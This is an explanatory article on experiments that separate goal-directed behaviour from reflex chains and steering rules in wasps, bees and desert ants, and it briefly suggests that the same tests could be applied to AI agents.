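# Telling goal pursuit from reflex in insects, and whether the same tests work on AI systems

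## What would show that an animal is pursuing a goal

Goal pursuit is behaviour organised around reaching some state, such as a stocked nest or a full stomach, whatever mechanism produces it. Biologists and psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about which animals are capable of it. Insects are often used as a hard case because a wasp or a bee does elaborate and useful things with a very small brain, yet can look foolish when somebody interferes. The question now also arises for artificial systems such as reinforcement learners, which are programs that adjust their behaviour to earn reward, and language-model agents, which are language models that run in a loop, taking actions and receiving the results.

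The nesting behaviour of digger wasps in the genus *Ammophila* shows why goal pursuit is hard to identify. Brockmann (1985) lists four steps: the female digs a burrow, stocks it with paralysed caterpillars, lays an egg on top of the food, and fills the burrow with soil or stones. Some females then pick up a pebble in their jaws and pound the filling flat. Others run several nests at once. A field study summarised in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling* found females that remembered the locations of up to nine nests and fed their young in order of age. At least four mechanisms could produce this behaviour, which looks like planning for the larva.

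The wasp's nesting behaviour might be a reflex chain, in which each step produces the stimulus for the next and the end result has no influence. The finished burrow would set off hunting, the full cell egg-laying, and the egg filling. The steps in such a chain are often fixed action patterns, which are stereotyped, largely unlearned movement sequences triggered by a particular stimulus. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on sand wasps, describes one in which the wasp drops her prey at the burrow entrance, runs down the shaft, turns round, comes out and pulls the prey in.

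A feedback controller acts to reduce the difference between the present state and a target state. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) took this idea from engineering and defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour steered by the remaining difference. Fly larvae do something similar. Cheng, in *Cognition Beyond Representation*, describes how a larva swings from side to side as it crawls. If a swing to the right brings a weaker smell of food, the next swing to the left is larger, so the larva ends up moving towards the stronger smell. A wasp that worked this way would keep bringing caterpillars until the cell held enough.

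Learning adds two more candidates, habits and goal-directed actions. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers whether or not the animal still values the outcome. A bee that has flown to one feeder a hundred times might keep flying there when she sees the usual landmarks, even if she no longer wants the food. A goal-directed action, in the narrow sense that learning researchers use, is one the animal does because it expects the action to bring an outcome it currently values. In the 2026 study *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, briefly trained mice pressed a lever less often when they had just had 45 minutes to fill up on the flavour of food it used to earn, so their pressing depended on what they wanted at the time. A goal-directed wasp would hunt because she expected hunting to stock the nest and wanted it stocked.

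Watching her succeed does not help to choose among the four. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) explain in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that where evolution has fitted an animal to its surroundings, "non-intentional behaviour will appear rational in canonical (i.e. natural) situations". In an ordinary nest, nobody steals the caterpillars after the wasp lays her egg and before she fills the burrow, so a wasp that fills it without checking does as well as one that checks, and saves some time. Training can have the same effect within a single lifetime or a single run of a program. A reinforcement learner that has solved one maze ten thousand times may have learned only a list of turns, but its behaviour will look planned as long as the maze stays the same.

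### Persistence and variation of means

An older literature tried to infer purpose from whether an animal persists until it reaches its end and varies its means when its way is blocked. The psychologist William James gave the classic statement in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, climbs the wall. A frog at the bottom of a tank swims straight up for air and, if it meets an upturned jar, swims back down and out around the rim. James called what Romeo and the frog do "the fixed end, the varying means" and took it as the sign of a mind.

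The marine biologist E. S. Russell gave a fuller list in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018), a chapter reprinted from a 1945 book. Goal-directed action, he wrote, normally continues until the goal is reached and then stops, changes when one method fails, and reaches the same end from different starting points. An overturned beetle stops struggling once it is upright, or if someone gives it an object to cling to. A dung beetle that has lost both hind legs rolls its ball with its middle legs and the stumps, though one without forelegs is helpless. Even *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives fixed in a tube, changes its method when irritating particles keep reaching it. It bends away, reverses the current it makes with its cilia, contracts into the tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, recently restated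 these marks, with more weight on how an action begins and on whether it ends because the animal registers success or gives up.

Simple machines also show persistence and a flexible path. A thermostat keeps the boiler on until the room reaches the set temperature, and keeps it on longer if somebody opens a window. A homing missile can reach its target from many starting points and by many paths. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe a torpedo that swings back towards a ship after a pod of noisy whales draws it off course. Rosenblueth and his colleagues called a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful, but not a clock, which moves in an orderly way towards no final condition. The psychologist William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, had held that nobody could explain striving towards a goal in mechanical terms. Since the torpedo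 shows both persistence and a flexible path, anyone defending McDougall's position needs some other evidence of striving.

Counting the torpedo as goal-directed means counting less plausible cases too. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. It therefore satisfies both standard definitions, which come from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that several independent variables govern the system. Bedau responds with the example of a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. Gravity and temperature are independent, but he argues that the pendulum still has no goal. A rule requiring two independent restoring forces would still admit a steel bob hanging above a magnet. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition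 is enough, and that an account of goals has to include what is good for the system.

James's test is more useful to an experimenter than Nagel's. The marble passes Nagel's test because it can reach the end by many paths. James also requires a detour, a move away from the end in order to get there. If a ridge is put in the bowl, the marble rests behind it, just as the filings rest against the card. But a detour does not settle whether an animal is pursuing a goal. James reports that frogs without cerebral hemispheres still found their way out from under the glass. If a drop of acid touches the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off, and if that foot has been amputated, the left one often wipes it off instead. Some physiologists of the time argued that no mere trigger could do this, since emptying one barrel of a shotgun does not make the other fire. But a second reflex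 that only prolonged irritation sets off would give the same result. So would a fixed list of responses in *Stentor*, although Russell notes that their order can vary.

### Changing one thing at a time

To tell goal pursuit from reflex, researchers need a circumstance in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, rather than a feature that all purposeful behaviour shares. In all the experiments in this field, the researcher lets the animal behave as usual, changes one thing and watches what it does next. The predictions below follow from the definitions and assume that the animal has the senses and limbs it would need to behave differently.

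| What the researcher changes | Reflex chain or habit | Feedback controller | Goal-directed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stage reached | Does whatever the present stimulus triggers, useful or not | Works on the new gap, if its senses register it | Redoes what is missing, skips what is done |
| The starting place | Makes the usual movements, even if they now lead elsewhere | Corrects course while the signal reaches it | Takes another route, if it knows one |
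| The value of the outcome | Carries on | Carries on, unless the target has shifted too | Slows or stops at once |
| The link between act and outcome | Carries on, though a habit may fade slowly | Carries on correcting, even to no effect | Stops once the animal learns that the act is useless |
| The available means | Repeats the old movement | Keeps closing the gap, even into a wall | Tries another act that it expects to work |

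Changing what an action leads to can overturn a first impression that an animal is pursuing a goal. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal that had reliably come before food, as if working for its meal. The experimenters then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. The pecking died away because the signal no longer led to food. When the bird stopped pecking, the food returned, and so did the pecking. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had been pecking in order to eat, it should have learned that holding back brought food. Instead, it had learned that the signal predicted food (Pavlovian learning), and it pecked at whatever predicted food, even when pecking cancelled the food.

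Suppose that two programs each control a simulated wasp, and that four yes-or-no facts describe its nest: dug, stocked, egg laid and filled. The chain program has four rules. It starts by digging, stocks when digging ends, lays when stocking ends, and fills when laying ends. The goal-checking program holds a description of the finished nest, in which all four facts are true. Before every act, it compares the nest with that description and does the earliest step that is missing. If nothing disturbs the nest, both programs are certain to dig, stock, lay and fill in that order, so observing even ten thousand undisturbed nests would not change the odds of which program is running.

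Now suppose the experimenter removes the caterpillars from under the egg once it is laid. A wasp running the chain program fills the burrow next, because laying has just ended, and seals the egg in without food. Under the goal-checking program, "stocked" is now false, so the wasp hunts again before filling the burrow. The experimenter can therefore tell the programs apart from one nest, which was impossible even after watching ten thousand undisturbed nests.

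Undoing a step rules out a blind chain of actions, but it doesn't show that the wasp is checking a goal. A third program has no picture of a finished nest, only rules tied to what is in front of the wasp. It digs if there is no burrow, stocks a burrow that has no food, lays an egg if there is food but no egg, and fills an open, stocked burrow that contains an egg. This program also goes hunting again. To distinguish it from goal-checking, the experimenter needs damage that no rule covers, such as a crack in the burrow wall. The goal-checking program as written would do no better, because cracks aren't on its list either. It would need a fuller description of a sound nest and a way to predict what each possible act would do to the nest. The narrow definition of goal-directed action adds this second requirement.

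In *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*, Smith (1978) studied an Australian *Paralastor* wasp that builds a curved mud funnel over its nest entrance in five stages. While twelve wasps were away fetching mud, Smith broke their nearly complete funnels back to earlier stages. All twelve rebuilt, and one did so seven times without flagging. Earlier experimenters, including McDougall, had taken repairs to damaged nests as a sign of intelligence.

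Smith's other manipulations suggest that the wasp builds in a chain of steps and inspects its work along the way. When Smith piled soil around the straight stem, reducing its height above ground, wasps still working on the stem extended it to within 4 millimetres of its former height. Wasps that had already begun the curve kept building despite the same change, until the mouth of the funnel ran into the soil. Stem height evidently mattered only while the wasps were building the stem, which would be odd if they were comparing the whole funnel with an image of the finished one.

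Then Smith made holes in the necks of four almost complete funnels. After delays ranging from minutes to 20 hours, all four wasps began a second funnel on top of the first, over the hole. Smith's explanation is that a hole in a funnel resembles the hole in the ground that starts funnel-building. The sample is small, and the four wasps could not grip the smooth inside of the funnel to plug the hole. A fifth, whose funnel was narrow enough to brace her legs against, plugged it neatly. This is a capability confound, a problem that recurs throughout this research. An animal may fail a test because it lacks the required skill, whatever its goal. The double funnel is evidence against the goal of building a nest of one particular shape, but weaker evidence against the goal of leaving no opening unguarded, since the funnel seems to keep out parasitic wasps.

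Heyes and Dickinson warn that when behaviour does not change, the experimenter may have altered the wrong thing. Rats that work for sugar water when hungry do not adjust their efforts when they become thirsty instead, unless they have drunk it while thirsty before. A researcher who did not know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about people, whose goal-directed actions will look like habits if the experimenter has not really spoiled the reward.

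### Five views

Researchers who share this logic disagree about which change shows that an animal has a goal. Some hold that insects run fixed routines. Their standard example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which repeats a single step endlessly, and Keijzer (2013) traces this example to an 1879 report by the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. Others hold that steering rules are enough, and that an ant correcting its course for home needs no further goal. Psychologists of learning reserve the word "goal" for an outcome the animal values, and look for behaviour that changes when the value does. A fourth group looks for new solutions. *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* (Kovac, 2026) and *Bumblebees can solve problems on their own* (Garcia de Jesús, 2026) describe untrained bumblebees that used a ball to get at sugar that was out of reach. A fifth group argues that a cleverer routine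 could always explain the behaviour, so researchers must find a signal in the brain that represents the goal and redirects the animal when they alter it.

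## The view that insects run fixed routines

On this view, a nesting wasp needs no goal to feed its larva, because a reflex chain of fixed action patterns is enough. The best-known evidence comes from Fabre's 1879 experiment, available in English in his *The Hunting Wasps* (1916).

Fabre studied *Sphex flavipennis*, a wasp that stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets. The female drags a cricket to the burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes down alone. While she was below, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She came up, fetched it back to the entrance and went down alone again, although she had been inside a moment before. Fabre moved the cricket forty times with one wasp, and she never pulled it straight in. In *The Ignorance of Instinct*, Fabre called the *Sphex* "illogical even, in circumstances outside of her regular routine".

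A reflex chain explains this easily. Setting a cricket down at the entrance triggers the wasp's visit below, and finding it there when she comes out triggers pulling it in. Finding it somewhere else triggers fetching it, which returns her to an earlier link in the chain. She then repeats the visit because nothing in the chain records that she has already looked.

The Dutch biologist Baerends found that *Ammophila* females that passed an open hole tended to close it, even if it was a dummy he had poked in the sand. One female was unplugging her own nest to bring in a caterpillar when she came upon an open hole and stuffed the clod she was carrying into it. She kept doing this until her nest was open. Once the caterpillar was inside, she closed her nest with the old clods lying nearby, as these wasps usually do, which meant taking them back out of the hole. Each act was a normal response to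 what was in front of her, but together they left the hole open again.

In a field experiment on the heath sand-wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026, *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*) offered females a paralysed caterpillar at the burrow entrance. Every wasp that was starting to dig rejected it, although she would have to hunt for one as soon as she finished. Of 33 wasps that had just finished digging, 30 accepted the caterpillar and laid an egg on it. A wasp that was digging in order to house a caterpillar might have set the offered one aside for later, though prey left in the open may soon disappear.

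Insects could run fixed routines and still remember things. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* compares digger wasps with a frog that carries its young to water. A single trigger, tadpoles on the frog's back, starts a whole stereotyped series in which the frog travels to a pool, inspects it, drops the tadpoles and goes home. The frog uses long-term spatial memory to find its way.

### How the story spread

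Fabre believed that God had created each species along with its behaviour, and he used the wasps to argue against evolution. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how the anecdote was retold after him. H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells repeated it in *The Science of Life* (1931) and compared the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels. In the same paragraph, they reported that an American *Sphex* had dragged her prey straight in after it had been moved several times.

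The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed that book among his references when he told the story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), but he did not name Fabre or mention the American wasp. He compared the behaviour to stored subroutines that a computer runs when it receives certain inputs. He wanted to show that mechanical means could produce intelligence, including human intelligence.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in his 1982 *Scientific American* column and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. He contrasted it with what people feel their own consciousness is like. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used the wasp in 1973 to illustrate a mechanistic explanation that doesn't appeal to intentions. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he discussed free will and the fear that people are sphexish too, only less obviously. The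 philosopher Peter Carruthers concluded that the wasp seems to have no conception of the overall goal of her actions.

Fabre used the story to separate animal instinct from the human mind, while Wooldridge used it to liken human minds to machines. Keijzer suggests that the story lasted partly because it suited both sides and neither had much reason to check it. NC State University still teaches the experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour.

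### How many wasps broke out

Fabre himself had found wasps that stopped repeating the routine. In a second colony of the same species, a wasp fetched the cricket two or three times, then seized it by the antennae and dragged it straight into her burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in a third place, the wasp he tested repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the quick learners were a minority.

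Keijzer collected the later tests. George and Elizabeth Peckham ran theirs in the United States around 1900, Baerends and then Walter Teschner worked on European species, and Ribi and Ribi studied an Australian one. Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test as part of a five-year field study.

| Test | Species | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis* | Up to 40 repeats in one colony, a few in another |
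| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | Broke out on three separate days, after about four, four and seven repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then broke out |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Broke out after three or four repeats at most |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Podalonia affinis*, one wasp | 15 repeats, then snatched the caterpillar before he could move it |
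| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | Several repeats, then broke out |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 broke out, 5 gave up looking for the prey, 4 stopped for other reasons |

Brockmann put the prey at fifteen spots between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance, in random order, and finally back where the wasp had left it. The wasps always pulled it in from there. Because she stopped at fifteen, nobody knows how long the twelve persistent wasps would have gone on.

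One long run of repetitions is weak evidence that a wasp can't break out of her routine. Suppose every wasp has the same chance *p* of breaking out on each trial. Of the 22 wasps that either finished Brockmann's series or broke out, 12 got through all fifteen trials. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁵ equal to 12/22 gives a *p* of about 4 per cent. At that rate, (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ is about 0.2, so one wasp in five would repeat herself forty times even though every one of them could break out. Fabre's wasps belonged to another species, and the chance surely differs between individuals. But a researcher who judges the rest by the most persistent wasp will greatly underestimate how readily they break out.

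Breaking out of the loop is also weak evidence of a goal. The wasp's response to a repeated stimulus may simply wear off, without her understanding anything. The Peckhams' wasp needed the most repeats on the last day, whereas she should have needed fewer on later days if she had learned that the extra visit was pointless. Baerends explained the escapes by a hierarchy of internal states, in which a wasp in the state for drawing in a caterpillar can switch between the few acts that belong to that state.

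The behaviour of Teschner's wasp number 91 is harder to explain as a fixed routine. She was nesting on a steep slope, where the caterpillar slid away without an experimenter moving it. Six times she brought it to the entrance, turned round and failed to catch it. The seventh time she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and held it back with her legs while she turned. This looks like a new means to the same end, but it is a single event in one wasp.

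### Whether checking again is a mistake

Fabre's experiment is evidence of a fixed routine only if the wasp's second inspection is useless. Brockmann found six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes back up. Prey pulled in backwards can also jam in the burrow, so Brockmann thought it useful for the wasp to reposition it and go in again. Some *A. sabulosa* wasps enter the burrow to turn round, and Teschner pointed out that Fabre's wasps may have done the same.

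A moved cricket may also mean that another animal has been at the nest. Females of *S. ichneumoneus* sometimes share a nest and fight if they meet inside, so entering an unchecked burrow with prey is risky, according to the Encyclopedia of Life. Parasites are another danger. Rosenheim (2021) reports in *A solitary ground-nesting wasp truncates its parental investment* that *Ammophila dysmica* cuts short its investment in a nest when it detects parasites.

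Inspecting the burrow is worthwhile for the wasp whenever *qL* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the probability that an intruder has got in, *L* is the loss if it goes undetected, and *c* is the loss from the time spent inspecting. A few seconds underground is a small loss compared with a larva. If each disturbance carries the same risk, the fortieth inspection is worth as much as the first. A wasp that could learn from thirty-nine inspections that found no intruder would lower her estimate of *q*, but another inspection might still be worthwhile.

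None of this makes the wasp goal-directed. Natural selection could have left her with a fixed response of going down whenever the prey has moved, because doing so was usually worthwhile. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change the risk during the wasp's life and see whether she inspects more or less often. Jeremy Field's team, whose study Neuroscience News summarised, found something close to this in *Ammophila*. Mothers relied on memory when opening a nest would expose the offspring to parasites, and checked again when the risk was lower. An inherited rule tied to the stage of the nest might still produce that pattern.

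### Undoing a finished step

Fabre's test belongs to a more general design, which researchers can use on anything that works in stages, including a software agent that repeats itself:

1. Record the usual order of steps and what normally follows each one.
2. Wait until the subject has finished a step, then undo it while the subject is away. In other trials, finish a step that it has not yet done.
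3. Handle the work of a comparison group in the same way, but leave it as it was.
4. Decide in advance how many times to repeat the change, and count the repeats for every individual.
5. Note whether the subject carries on regardless, skips what is already done, repairs only what is missing or restarts from the beginning.
6. Make the same damage where the subject can easily reach it, to check that it is able to do the repair.

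Baerends applied this design to provisioning. The *A. adriaansei* females he studied first gave each larva a single caterpillar. After a day or more, they visited the nest without prey and then brought one or two more caterpillars. Later they made another visit without prey, followed by a last delivery of three or more. He replaced the natural burrows with plaster ones so he could count the caterpillars and change their number.

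If each delivery triggered the next, the wasp should bring her usual number whatever the nest contained. If she was working towards a well-fed larva, she should bring more when food was short and less when it was plentiful. As Keijzer recounts, the wasp used her visits without prey to check the larva's growth and the remaining food, and what she found affected her deliveries for the rest of that day and even the next.

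The egg-laying visit does not have the same effect. Field's team gave some mothers a larger first caterpillar as the mothers prepared their burrows. Those mothers later waited longer before bringing more food, but Neuroscience News reports that they decided by checking the larva again, not by remembering the first caterpillar. So a wasp can handle and bury a caterpillar without using its size to plan the next feed.

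If a mother wasp decides how much food to deliver using only what she remembers from her inspection, she should fail to replace food that disappears later in the day, whereas a wasp that checked for a shortage at each delivery would replace it. Relying on memory can also lead to mistakes in ordinary life. According to the University of Exeter, mothers made more mistakes when they had more offspring or when a death had changed the feeding order.

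Oi and colleagues found that inspecting a nest changed how wasps responded to prey within minutes. Of 25 females offered a caterpillar just before they opened a nest to inspect it, 22 rejected it. Of 25 offered one just after inspecting, 21 took it. The two moments were often less than a minute apart. If the wasps followed a routine of accepting prey whenever they were caring for young, they would have accepted the caterpillars both before and after inspecting.

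A mother's next step depends on what she finds in the nest. She puts off feeding if the egg has not hatched, abandons a nest with parasites, and brings caterpillars to a healthy larva. If the larva is dead, she lays a new egg. This behavior is much more flexible than Wooldridge's subroutine, but, as with the simulated wasp, a few rules tied to the state of the nest would be enough to produce it.

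### How a local rule can look like a plan

Smith's mud wasps, which rebuilt their broken funnels, show how much such rules can achieve. Smith also gave an almost complete funnel from another nest to each of four wasps that had built only a few millimetres of stem. A wasp following a fixed sequence of movements should have kept building stem, while one aiming at a finished funnel should have completed the new one. Three wasps completed their new funnels. The fourth tore hers down and sealed her empty nest, probably because the new funnel half blocked the entrance.

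Smith's own model shows, though, that a wasp doesn't need an image of the finished funnel to complete a borrowed one. Before adding each pellet of mud, the wasp looks for the feature that starts the next stage. If it is missing, she looks for the feature that started the present stage, and if that is missing too, she searches for any of the five features she knows. She resumes from an earlier stage if the funnel is broken and skips ahead if it is borrowed, because she continues from whichever stage the funnel looks like.

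The wasps appear to stop building the curved section when the funnel's opening reaches a certain angle. Smith tilted three funnels until the opening was vertical. All three wasps extended the curve until the opening was back to about 20 degrees from the horizontal, and only then began the bell. The same rule explains why funnels on steep banks have shorter curves, since their openings reach that angle sooner. A wasp needs only to stop curving at about 20 degrees to produce the same opening angle on any slope, though somebody who saw only the finished funnels might conclude that it knew what shape it wanted.

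A wasp following local rules should build differently from one with a picture of the whole funnel when a part looks right but is in the wrong place. Smith cut off five nearly finished funnels near the base and moulded the stumps into a false curve. A wasp with a picture of the whole funnel should have corrected the curve and restored the usual shape. Three wasps accepted the curve and built the rest on top of it, producing dwarf funnels. The other two extended the stem to its proper length, but at the new angle. None of the five restored the usual shape, although each got one measurement right.

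Hole repairs are harder to explain with Smith's model. Wasps repaired all four bells he had removed a piece from, and all four necks he pierced early enough for them to reach the hole. The building sequence has no stage for mending holes, so Smith proposed separate repair routines triggered by certain kinds of damage. He may be right, but no experiment can count against the theory if its defenders can add a new routine each time the wasps succeed, so they need to list the routines before the next test.

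### Honeybee comb

Gallo and Chittka (2018), in *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*, make a similar complaint about explanations of the honeycomb. They do not deny that bees have inborn routines. Bees raised in round plastic cells, with no experience of comb, still built hexagonal cells, though these varied a lot in size and were often oddly arranged. But bees also correct one another's work and use five-sided and seven-sided cells to join misaligned combs.

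Much of this flexibility needs only local adjustments. *Honeybees adapt to a range of comb cell sizes* (2025) reports that bees given 3D-printed foundations with cells of the wrong size sometimes merged cells that were too small, and used other methods, such as tilting, on larger ones. A bee could do this by adjusting the space in front of her, without any idea of the whole comb. A colony that spent a week in orbit on the space shuttle built cells of normal size that no longer sloped consistently downwards, as expected if gravity controls the slope and other cues control the size.

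The strongest evidence against the fixed-routine view is also some of the oldest. In work published in 1814, the Swiss naturalist François Huber found that bees avoid attaching comb to glass. He gave a colony a hive with a glass roof and floor, and the bees built sideways from one wooden wall towards another. Before they reached the second wall, he covered it with glass. If each piece of comb triggered the next, the bees should have kept building until they met the glass. If they were aiming for a good place to attach the comb, they could change course earlier.

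Huber's bees turned the comb through 90 degrees before it reached the glass. Gallo and Chittka estimate that the comb was still at least 5 centimetres from the glass, or half a day's building. To make the bend, the bees built cells two to three times as wide on the outside as on the inside. When Huber moved the glass back into their path, they changed direction again.

Perhaps the bees had learned from the roof that wax sticks badly to glass, and avoided it on sight. Gallo and Chittka doubt this, since a sheet of glass in front of wood is hard for a bee to see, and many of the builders were not facing it. They suggest that scouts may have tested the wall by touch. Or the comb-building bees, which hang together in clusters, may have reached the wall before the wax did and moved to where they could get a grip. The comb would then follow the bees without any of them needing to know where the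 comb was going.

Huber also reported that bees seemed to anticipate damage. When a comb broke away from the roof of a hive one winter, the bees propped it up with wax pillars and cross-beams, then strengthened the attachments of the other combs, which had not fallen. A rule for mending visible damage would explain only the first repair. A broader rule, under which a collapse triggers strengthening everywhere, would explain both, and Gallo and Chittka accept that such a rule might have evolved. They find it much less plausible that bees evolved a ready response to sheets of glass. They argue that, at some point, a long list of special routines becomes a more complicated explanation than bees having some grasp of the result.

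That argument depends on observations that are two centuries old and do not record what each bee did. Gallo and Chittka call for repeating the experiments while observing individual bees. It would be useful to add a fine mesh that keeps the bees from touching the glass but leaves it visible. If the comb still turned, neither scouts testing the wall by touch nor clusters losing their grip could explain it.

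## The view that steering rules are enough

A fixed routine cannot take a foraging ant home, because each outward trip ends in a different place. In Tunisia in 1969, the zoologist Rüdiger Wehner saw a desert ant of the genus *Cataglyphis* seize a dead fly and run straight to an inconspicuous hole more than 100 metres away. Dhein's history of the field, *The cognitive map debate in insects* (2023), describes how that run set the course of Wehner's career. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports that these ants make trips of up to 1,200 metres.

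Wehner came to explain such journeys by a few separate, simple procedures. The ant keeps a running estimate of the way home, steers by remembered views, and searches when neither brings it to the nest. Thomas Collett and Barbara Webb have explained insect behaviour along similar lines. On this account, the insect is a feedback controller. It turns when its heading or its view differs from the one it needs, and it has no general map or plan.

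### Adding up the journey

Path integration means keeping a running estimate of the distance and direction home by adding up one's own movements. Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 60 metres north, 40 metres east and 30 metres south. It has walked 130 metres and is now 30 metres north and 40 metres east of the nest. The straight route home is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres long, in a direction 53 degrees west of south.

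An ant can keep track of where it is relative to the nest without remembering each leg of its route. It needs to carry only two numbers from one step to the next, its distance and its bearing from the nest. Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual navigation in insects*, set out a rule for updating them at every step. If the ant is a distance *r* from the nest and takes a short step of length *s* at an angle *δ* to the line running outwards from the nest, its distance grows by *s* cos *δ* and its bearing changes by (*s* sin *δ*)/*r* radians. For example, an ant 50 metres out that steps one metre sideways is still about 50 metres out, but its bearing has changed by about one degree.

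Real ants use a slightly less exact method. When researchers made them walk out through a bent channel and then released them on open ground, the ants misjudged the way home by a predictable angle. The error took them back towards the first leg of the journey, where they were more likely to meet a familiar route, so Wehner and colleagues think it is useful. On ordinary trips, the errors cancel out because of the way the ants move about.

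The ant gets its directions from the sky, mainly from the pattern of polarised light around the sun. Ants and bees have an inborn template of this pattern that is much simpler than the real one. Researchers worked out the template's form from the mistakes the insects made when they could see only a small patch of sky.

### Moving the ant

An experimenter can test whether an ant knows where its nest is, or only how far and in which direction to run, by catching it at a feeder and releasing it on unfamiliar open ground. If released 100 metres east of the feeder, the ant in the example would still run 50 metres in a direction 53 degrees west of south, and would end up 100 metres east of its nest. *Cataglyphis* ants do this, then search in loops around the place where the nest should have been. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* reports that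 they search more widely after a longer trip, when their estimate is likely to be worse.

We can infer little about what the ant wants from its missing the nest by 100 metres, because on a bare salt pan it can't detect that somebody has moved it. A person driven there in a closed van would do no better. Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, gave ants more information by testing them on a familiar route lined with landmarks. They let the ants run home from the feeder to the nest, then took them back to the start and made them repeat the run several times.

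Suppose the feeder is 10 metres north of the nest. After the first run, the ant's estimate reads zero. After the second, it reads 10 metres south of the nest, and after the third, 20 metres south, although the ant is at the nest each time. By this estimate, home is now to the north. When Andel and Wehner's ants were free to follow their estimate, they ran away from the nest, even though they had seen the landmarks on every run and could have learned that the nest always lies south of the feeder.

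Path integration can also take an ant to food. Collett, Collett and Wehner, in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, describe the ant as subtracting its present position estimate from the one it remembers from an earlier visit to the feeder, then walking the difference. Neurons in the fly brain compare present and intended headings in a similar way. If the feeder is 40 metres east and 30 north of the nest, and a tunnel lets the ant out 10 metres east and 50 north of the nest, the ant needs to go 30 metres east and 20 south. Ants that came out of such a tunnel in the wrong place ran straight towards the feeder.

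The ant could not have made that run by habit, because it had never practised getting from the tunnel's exit to the feeder. It must have stored something about the feeder that it could use from a new starting place, though this may have been only a pair of numbers.

### Stilts and stumps

Path integration also requires a measure of distance. A French researcher proposed in 1904 that ants measure distance by their leg movements, but nobody tested the idea until 2006, when Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf changed the length of the ants' legs.

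Researchers trained desert ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants to make stilts, and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They gave each ant some food and put it in a longer channel parallel to the first. Then they recorded where the ant stopped running steadily and began to pace back and forth, which showed where it expected the nest to be. The ants then went back to their nest, and the researchers tested them again the next time they came to the feeder. Each group had 25 ants, and the table gives the median distances.

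| Legs on the run home | Walked out on normal legs | Walked out on the altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

If an ant repeats the number of steps it took on the way out, it will go too far when put on stilts for the trip home and stop short when its legs are cut to stumps. The error should disappear when the ant makes both trips on the altered legs, and it did. This second result also rules out injury or confusion from the operation as the cause of the error.

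The size of the overshoot is harder to explain. High-speed film showed that stilts lengthened the ants' strides by about 14 per cent, which should have taken them to roughly 11.6 metres. The researchers came close to the real figure only by assuming that ants on stilts walked faster than they did in the test. A follow-up that compared all the ants at the same stride frequency gave a better fit. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes how ants also measure distance by the movement of the ground's image across their eyes, though how they combine this with information from their strides is unclear.

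### Matching a remembered view

An ant that relied only on its running estimate of the way home would often miss a nest entrance the size of a coin, because errors build up in the estimate. It corrects them with landmarks. To study landmark use separately, researchers catch ants that have just run all the way home, so that their estimate of the remaining distance is zero. An ant released on featureless ground then searches around the point of release. If it is released near a copy of the landmarks that surrounded its nest, it goes to them and searches where the nest would be.

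Wehner and colleagues placed three black cylinders around an ant nest, with the nest at the centre. When they moved the cylinders twice as far from the centre, the ants no longer concentrated their search there, so they had not learned a rule such as "look in the middle". When the researchers also doubled the cylinders' size, so that they looked as large from the centre as before, the ants searched there again, though less precisely. The ants seem to remember a flat image of the scene and move in a way that reduces the difference between that image and what they currently see.

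An ant's memory of a scene is tied to the part of the eye that saw it. Ants that learned a scene with one eye covered could not use the memory after experimenters moved the cap to the other eye. Memories also did not transfer between different parts of a single eye. To match the remembered image, an ant therefore has to face the way it did when it learned the scene.

A rule this crude can look like knowledge of a whole landscape. One of Wehner's nests lay in the middle of a small salt pan surrounded by low shrubs, and ants released up to 30 metres away in several directions found their way back. Ants from another nest also headed for the centre of the salt pan, though they had never been there. They were slower, because the view from their own nest was similar but not identical. These ants went to a nest that wasn't theirs, in a place they could not have had a map of.

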